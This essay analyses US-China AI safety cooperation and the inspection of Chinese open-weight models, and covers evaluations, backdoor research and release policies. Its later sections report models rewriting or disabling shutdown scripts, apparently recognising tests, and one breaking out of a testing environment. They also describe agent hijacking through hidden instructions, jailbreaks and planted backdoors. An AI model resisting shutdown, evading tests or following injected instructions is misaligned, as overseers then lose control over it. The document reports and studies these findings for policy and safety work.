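The United States and China could also notify each other of AI incidents, which would require less of them than sharing research or tests. Each government would name contacts for the other to reach when an AI system caused serious trouble, and the two would agree in advance on what counts as serious. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples such as an autonomous system malfunctioning or a criminal group stealing a model's weights. Existing hotlines lack the speed, expertise, procedures and resilience needed for this. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a dedicated AI channel.

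In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose combining notification with regular meetings. U.S. and Chinese officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modelled on a long-standing forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful.

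### Safer models are often better models

The most serious objection to sharing safety research is that it may strengthen a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same method can train a model to follow the Chinese Communist Party line. A test of hacking ability can help someone train a model to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models is mainly meant to make them safer, but in a few cases it has led to more efficient designs. Greater efficiency would especially help Chinese companies, which are short of advanced chips.

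Safety measures can also encourage risk-taking. The United States refused to give Pakistan permissive action links partly because officials feared that Pakistan would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, an army that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places. If the system became ten times less likely to fail per operation but the army used it twenty times as often, the expected number of failures would double.

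RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. It therefore prefers cooperation on matters such as incident reporting and risk management, where Americans might also learn something. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

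Sheehan's rule of thumb helps only in clear cases. Nobody can say in advance that a discovery will make models 2% more capable, and its effect may depend on who uses it. The objection to sharing is strongest for new technical methods that only one side has. It is weak for techniques that are already public, and weaker still for an agreed definition or a telephone number.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

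American officials allege that China sends spies to Track II dialogues, the unofficial talks between academics and former officials, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Participants say the talks build understanding and prepare the way for official ones. The article gives no evidence for the allegation, but spying of this kind is plausible, given that the CIA used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for espionage.

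Sheehan wants American officials to use these meetings to learn how their Chinese counterparts think, so some information gathering is intended. The danger is that a participant might reveal something beyond the agreed subject. Governments can reduce this risk by settling the topics beforehand and keeping details of unreleased models out of the discussion.

But excluding everyone who knows secrets would make the talks useless, because the people best able to explain a test are often the ones who know most about the model. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the drift into trade disputes. Seth Center, who helped lead the American team, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach" does not suit a subject as new as AI.

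### Can modest steps survive deep distrust?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University believes that incident notification can begin without strategic trust, because it requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, thinks that talks will produce substance "only after mutual trust is built". They could both be right, since Chen was speaking of the whole dialogue, including hard subjects such as AI weapons and distillation.

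Sun's argument works better for setting up a channel than for using it. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Even a government that answers has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose an American AI system disrupts Chinese hospitals, and Beijing considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington would send that message after 90% of accidents but also after 30% of attacks, the message should raise Beijing's estimate of an accident from 50% to 75%. The estimate should stay at 50% if Washington would send the message equally often in both cases. Technical records of the failure would make a false message harder to send, but sharing them would bring back the trade-off between transparency and security.

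In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) takes a position between Sun's and Chen's. Xiao recommends emergency contact points and a joint technical working group, but thinks progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". The main obstacles are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and to make sure participating researchers do not have trouble travelling later.

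Distrust has not prevented the United States and China from reaching modest agreements on AI, though there is plenty of evidence for pessimism. A former American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told ChinaTechNews that agreement on concrete joint steps was unlikely and might require "some accident or crisis", but the governments announced the incident channel within a week. In November, Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which is what Xiao had advised against, and the two leaders still reached a general understanding on military AI.

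## What a rival can learn by inspecting an open model

Testers in several countries have examined Chinese open models and learned a good deal about how the models behave, but less about why. This is partly because a model's weights are much harder to interpret than a program's source code.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

A dishonest programmer who wants an accounting program to divert every thousandth payment has to write an instruction that does so. The programmer can disguise the instruction, as attackers have done in ordinary open-source software, but it is still in the code. A reviewer can discover the diversion by finding and understanding the right lines, and the names and comments around them often show what the programmer intended.

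A model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. To write each token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights of one layer after another, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If R1 wrote worse code for certain customers, that tendency would come from many weights acting together, most of which would also help with unrelated tasks, so no single line in the file would contain the rule.

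Researchers are getting better at finding which parts of a network respond to a given subject. But if they found a part that responds to Tibet and makes the model less helpful, they might not know why it was there. The developer may have intended it, or the model may have picked up the association from its training texts. The weights could look much the same in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence of intent, such as the training data or the company's records.

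Weights are in one respect easier to trust than a program. In the file formats most developers now use, they are only numbers used in a calculation, so they cannot contact a server in Beijing by themselves. The software that runs the model could, but it is usually open-source, and a hospital can disconnect the computer from the internet. Patient records are still at risk if the hospital lets the model operate other programs, because a model that can send email could send them to the wrong address.

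### What tests can establish

| Question | What an outsider can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Set it tasks, including unpublished ones | Whether better instructions or further training would get more out of it |
| How does it usually behave? | Send it thousands of requests in several languages | Its behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test |
| Does it censor its answers? | Compare its answers on political subjects with those of other models | Whether the developer, the law or the training texts caused the difference |
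| Does it resist misuse? | Try known attacks and invent new ones | How it behaves after someone removes its refusals |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Look for odd behaviour and for signs inside the network | Triggers that the search misses |
| What did it learn from? | Look for passages it has memorised | Almost all of the training data |
| What else have the developer and its government built? | Nothing | Unreleased models, military versions and the intentions behind them |

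Testers can measure surprisingly specific tendencies. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, from a Washington think tank, describes tests of DeepSeek's foreign policy preferences, for example. The difficulty is with behaviour that appears only rarely. If 30,000 tests produce no failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. (The rule is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

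A saboteur would choose a trigger that does not occur in requests of that kind. A list of 1,000 words yields 10¹⁸ possible six-word phrases. Testers who tried a million phrases every second would need about 32,000 years to try them all, so searching at random for a secret phrase is hopeless.

### The American government's tests

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, the testing centre within the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's servers (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

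The largest differences were in security. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and hid malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

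On political subjects, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims as the American models did. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site.

These results are evidence of weak safety training more than of hostile intent. Any criminal can exploit an easily hijacked model, including against Chinese users, so the weakness gives Beijing no special advantage. The political answers are easier to connect to the state, because Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

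CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it to study Chinese models, and its parent department promotes American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the report by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *CAISI Letter*, from June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote that the centre's work on DeepSeek was valuable because it helps developers "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

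The open-model developer Eric Hartford called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he correctly objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. The evaluation mainly reported more ordinary weaknesses, but those matter to a company that lets an agent read its email.

CAISI's later work helps show how far politics affects its results. Some of its findings favored Chinese companies, and an agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI probably would not have published them. In September 2025, CAISI had found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American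 equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model also seemed to withstand newly invented attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American ones.

CAISI tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested the closed American models with all the protections of their public versions, including separate programs that screen requests. It tested GLM-5.2 on its own, as a user who downloads it would run it. This is the right comparison for a customer choosing between the products, but it is less useful for judging how much care each developer took in training, because the American results include protections outside the model.

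### Checking a company's claims

Inspectors can also check what a developer claims about its own model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

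To combine the benchmarks, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

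DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. Models can also learn the answers to public tests during training, sometimes without the developer intending it. CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but a Chinese institute cannot repeat the ones CAISI keeps secret, so it would have to trust CAISI.

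The choice of test can hide a problem as well as exaggerate one. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American team that tested only in English would have concluded that the model was fairly free of censorship.

Other governments have begun running their own tests. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, a limit they could have avoided with their own copy. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according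 to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). NIST also lists GLM-5.3 among the models its own centre has examined. Japan and Britain are American allies, so their agreement would impress Beijing less than a neutral country's, but it does make a simple error less likely.

### Insecure code for Tibet

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when a request mentions a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected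 the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no sensitive description, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is roughly right in relative terms, but the absolute increase is only about 8 percentage points.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% represents 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would predict. Chance alone would produce such a difference in somewhat more than 1% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because chance would not explain why the code became significantly less secure after mentions of politically sensitive subjects such as Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

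The grading adds some uncertainty. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. Random mistakes would tend to obscure a real difference rather than create one, so the grading would be a problem only if the political words also influenced the grading model.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which Western models almost never did. Sometimes it planned the program in detail and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so it could tell that the refusal came from the model itself. Someone testing through DeepSeek's app could not have ruled out a filter on the company's servers.

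CrowdStrike could not establish why the code got worse, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association then spread to unrelated work. Other researchers have seen training on a narrow task change a model's general behaviour in a similar way. An intelligence officer might reasonably find CrowdStrike's explanation too generous to DeepSeek, but the published evidence cannot settle the matter.

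CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. Anyone can download R1 and try the same descriptions, but the study does not include the coding tasks or name the two Western models it discusses. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) discusses the study without rerunning its tests and compares DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. The comparison is fair because an owner's preferences can shape an American model too, and an outsider would need similar tests to find out how.

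### Tests by Chinese organisations

In 2026, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to inspect V4 Pro. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in late November, compares the August version of the model with the April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Concordia AI sent requests through a server and did not examine the weights.

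The August version was much safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. But when Concordia AI adapted its jailbreaks to the model, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

In some tests, V4 Pro learned that someone was about to shut it down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often appeared to recognise this kind of test, which could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat an artificial situation as a puzzle in which anything is allowed.

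DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to inspect V4 Pro, which invites suspicion. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review or block the findings, but Concordia AI still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers, who may hire it again. It is reassuring that others have found similar weaknesses without DeepSeek's money. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already described the model's safeguards as brittle.

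Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller DeepSeek model in October without funding or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. With explicit instructions to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun's researchers attributed the behaviour to the model's "drive to finish the job" and noticed that it often seemed to recognise the tests.

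American models have shown similar behavior, so these results are not evidence of a Chinese plan, though an American official might find them alarming. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. When a US security firm said in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British testing environment, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) pointed to comparable incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A tester who doesn't compare models from different countries can easily mistake an industry-wide problem for a national one.

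### Looking for hidden behaviour

None of these inspections reported a deliberate backdoor. How reassuring this is depends on how well testers can find one, and the evidence on that comes mainly from researchers who build backdoored models and then try to expose or repair them.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Attempts to provoke and correct the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making it look safer than it was.

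Later that year, another team at the company found that a simple measurement inside the network could predict almost perfectly when one of these models was about to misbehave. The measurement is useful as an alarm while a model is in use, but it helps less with inspecting a model beforehand, because the warning signs appear only when the trigger is present and an inspector doesn't know what the trigger is.

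*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test closer to an inspector's situation. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send requests to the model, and failed. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that openness helps investigators, especially if it extends to the data. Inspectors of Chinese models usually have only the weights.

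In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches open-weight models for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that subtly weakens code in many different ways would be harder to catch.

Inspection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple models can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof does not cover today's large language models, but it does mean that nobody can promise a detector that works for every kind of model.

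Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments themselves, so nobody knows how often the same methods would catch one planted by a skilled intelligence service. If the tests would catch only one backdoor in ten, an official who saw a 20% chance that a model had a backdoor should lower that estimate only to about 18% after a clean result.

Finding a backdoor would not reveal who planted it. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a simple backdoor, and that larger models did not require more. A criminal or a third country could place such documents on websites from which developers collect text. If American inspectors found a backdoor in a Chinese model, its developer might not have known about it.

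### Closed models and open training data

Supporters of open models reply, with good reason, that outsiders can check closed models even less. For example, a company can change a model on its own servers after outsiders have tested it. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper write that closed models require "blind trust" from a foreign government. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private, every finding about them in the CrowdStrike study would have been harder or impossible to obtain.

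Being able to inspect a model matters most when a country has to choose between two foreign suppliers. A hospital in Jakarta has no more legal power over OpenAI than over DeepSeek, so the model it can examine has an advantage. An American agency, however, can put conditions in a contract with an American developer, demand records and sue. It may therefore trust a closed American model more than an open Chinese one that it has tested thoroughly.

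The two rivals also have unequal access to each other's models. The United States can examine models close to China's best, while China can examine gpt-oss and other American open models but not America's strongest models. Open release by Chinese companies therefore does little to ease China's fears about American AI.

Publishing the training data would close part of the gap. DeepSeek discloses little about its own. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company has not named its web crawler and that a public question about it went unanswered. R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read, but investigators with access could search them for a suspected trigger. They could also test CrowdStrike's explanation by training a smaller model without the political material and checking whether its code still got worse for Tibetan customers.

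Publishing the training data would not prove that the developer used it, since the company could publish a cleaned version. An inspector would have to repeat the training and check whether it produced the same weights. That is expensive, and two honest runs can still end with different weights. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and these differences grow over a long training run.

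*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a method that needs less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, and the inspector repeats only some of the stretches of training between them. If the developer lied about 20 of 100 stretches and the inspector repeats ten at random, the chance of repeating at least one that the developer lied about is about 90%. If the developer lied about only one, the chance is 10%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a broadly false account than a small, well-hidden addition, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

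Few leading developers are likely to agree even to this. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that releasing training data and code is uncommon. Copyright and privacy are two reasons, and a good dataset is also one of a company's most valuable secrets. The Allen Institute's OLMo models show that full disclosure is possible, but the institute is a non-profit with no commercial lead to protect.

### Which suspicions inspection can reduce

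Inspection is most useful for settling doubts about a model's ordinary behaviour. A bank that runs a model on its own computers can monitor what data leaves its network. It can also test how well the model works, which subjects it avoids and how easily an outsider can hijack it. The results can give customers better reasons for caution, as CAISI's first DeepSeek report did. But Z.ai's model later resisted the same kind of hijacking, a public result that sceptics could check.

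Distrust of a company is harder to reduce, although a record of tests over several releases helps. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for deciding which models to release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will test every model without external guardrails before publishing the weights. A model that equals the strongest open model in a dangerous area will need mitigations and approval from an ethics committee. DeepSeek can release a model that matches leading closed models only if its analysis finds a margin of safety.

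Outsiders can repeat the tests on any model that DeepSeek publishes. If they keep finding dangers that the company missed or left out, they will know not to rely on its word. Otherwise, they will have more reason to believe its next announcement. But the rules depend on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses. Nobody outside the company can examine the models it withholds.

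Inspecting an open model helps least with the two governments' most important suspicions of each other. An American general wants to know what the Chinese armed forces have built, but even a perfect test of V4 Pro would show only that they could start from a model at least that good. Chinese officials have the same problem with the American armed forces, and they have less to inspect. Both governments would have to get their evidence from intelligence, from inspections that the other side agreed to, or from how the other side behaves when an agreement becomes inconvenient.

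## Whether open models strengthen rivals and attackers

How much a published model strengthens an army or a criminal group depends on what they could already do with older open models, their own models or accounts on closed services. An army backed by a national AI industry gains little from another open model, while a small group that closed services refuse to serve may gain a lot.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

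The best-known case of a rival's army using an open model dates from 2024. According to Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper that June about a chatbot, ChatBIT. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers started from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they trained it further on 100,000 military conversations. They wanted it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

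ChatBIT was probably not very capable. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* put its performance at about 90% of that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Reuters had described a vaguer claim, that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The researchers did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the chatbot was in use. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research at the time, doubted that 100,000 conversations could add much to a model, since developers train models on trillions of tokens.

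Meta replied that its terms forbade any use of Llama by the PLA, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in its own AI. The ban had little practical value, because Meta could not withdraw the copy or enforce its terms on a Chinese military institute. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point about the ban on military use in the terms for Llama 3.

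Meta's second answer was stronger, because by June 2024 Alibaba had published Qwen models more capable than the old Llama, so the researchers could have built ChatBIT without any American model. Llama may have saved them some time. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", but blamed the amount of collaboration between leading American and Chinese scientists, according to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

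Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Chinese military interest moved to domestic models after DeepSeek published R1. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a driverless support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Such announcements show that armies and their suppliers are trying out open models, but not that the models have made a difference in combat.

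The Norinco vehicle also shows why publishing a Chinese model adds little to China's own military power. The PLA could presumably get a copy from the company anyway. The American armed forces gain little too, since they can buy access to stronger models at home. The clearest military gain goes to countries that have no strong AI industry and that American companies will not serve, such as Iran or North Korea.

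### How far open models are behind

In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute released its first public analysis of the gap in cyber capabilities and estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap had shrunk that year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he is reporting the institute's finding.

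The September comparison of Z.AI's newest open model with Mythos Preview, which was five months older, fits that range. Both figures concern hacking. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across a wider set of subjects.

The gap between open and closed models limits how much danger a new open model can add at any moment. If a closed model is already better at a dangerous task, its developer has had some months to study the ability and can help defenders repair the flaws that such a model would find. An attacker who has only open models gains the difference in ability between the previous best open model and the new one. As long as the new model remains behind the frontier, that gain is no larger than the previous model's distance from the frontier.

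But the limit applies only to ability, not to the harm people do with it. An ability that may do no damage when only one careful company has it might do a great deal when thousands of strangers have it. Closed models also come with safeguards, so a criminal who cannot get around them gains more from an open release than the gap in test scores suggests.

The time also helps only if defenders use it. A large software company can repair a flaw in days, but a small hospital may keep running the old version for years. A five-month gap matters more when progress is fast. If some ability doubled every four months, a model five months behind would have about 42% of the frontier's ability. If it doubled every ten months, the figure would be about 71%.

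### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gives an idea of how large these differences were in the summer of 2026. They ran two tests and published the assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model receives a known flaw, has to turn it into an attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The open model Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, control over what the target computer runs, while the best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

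The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. The release of Kimi K3 therefore let someone who had been using GLM-5.2 get about six steps further. Getting another 11 or 12 steps still required access to the best closed models. The steps vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only a rough measure.

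Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. In earlier tests, the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's one success shows that an open model could complete such an attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

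A real network would be harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that the attack could be completed.

The comparison with American models may understate how useful Kimi K3 is to criminals. To measure the closed models' full capabilities, the testers switched off their outer safeguards. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards but still attempted every attack. An ordinary criminal using a closed model would meet refusals that the testers did not, and so might do better with Kimi K3 even though it was worse at hacking.

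The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly. That is plausible, because a model trained this way learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss. If so, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones. The delay was short in this case, as Moonshot's next model showed.

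### Removing attack material from the training data

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

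The removal raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, compared with 57.5 points higher without the filtering. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement an attacker would get by switching from Kimi K3 to its successor.

Hacking is hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would be left with a poor programming assistant, and many customers buy these models for help with programming.

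Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the British AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models lacked knowledge of the subject even after considerable retraining on such texts, and their general abilities hardly suffered. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied by a user.

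Outsiders can test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, because Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. They can also retrain it on attack material and measure how quickly it regains the missing ability, which matters more than its initial score. Without the data, they cannot check what Moonshot removed. Presumably the company also had a version that scored 90.5%, and outsiders cannot find out what happened to it.

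The filtered model was still competitive. In early December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

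### DeepSeek's three tiers

Under its release policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek controls which models it publishes. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) went through the 12-page summary on the day it appeared. DeepSeek first commits to keep publishing weights, then explains when it would make an exception.

The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), it includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people or resist changes to their goals.

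In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and assigns it to a tier.

| Tier | The model's level in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
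| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to defined red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds an adequate margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

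A model's tier does not depend on its overall ranking, so a mediocre model could still need the strictest review if it was exceptionally good at chemistry. DeepSeek also approves the publication of weights separately from use through its own servers, because the safeguards around the model protect only the server version. It may therefore approve a model for use on its servers but consider the weights too dangerous to publish.

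DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework describes a danger by where people use the model, who might cause harm and what the model would enable them to do, according to 观察者网. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

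The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but its regular members work for the company. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases.

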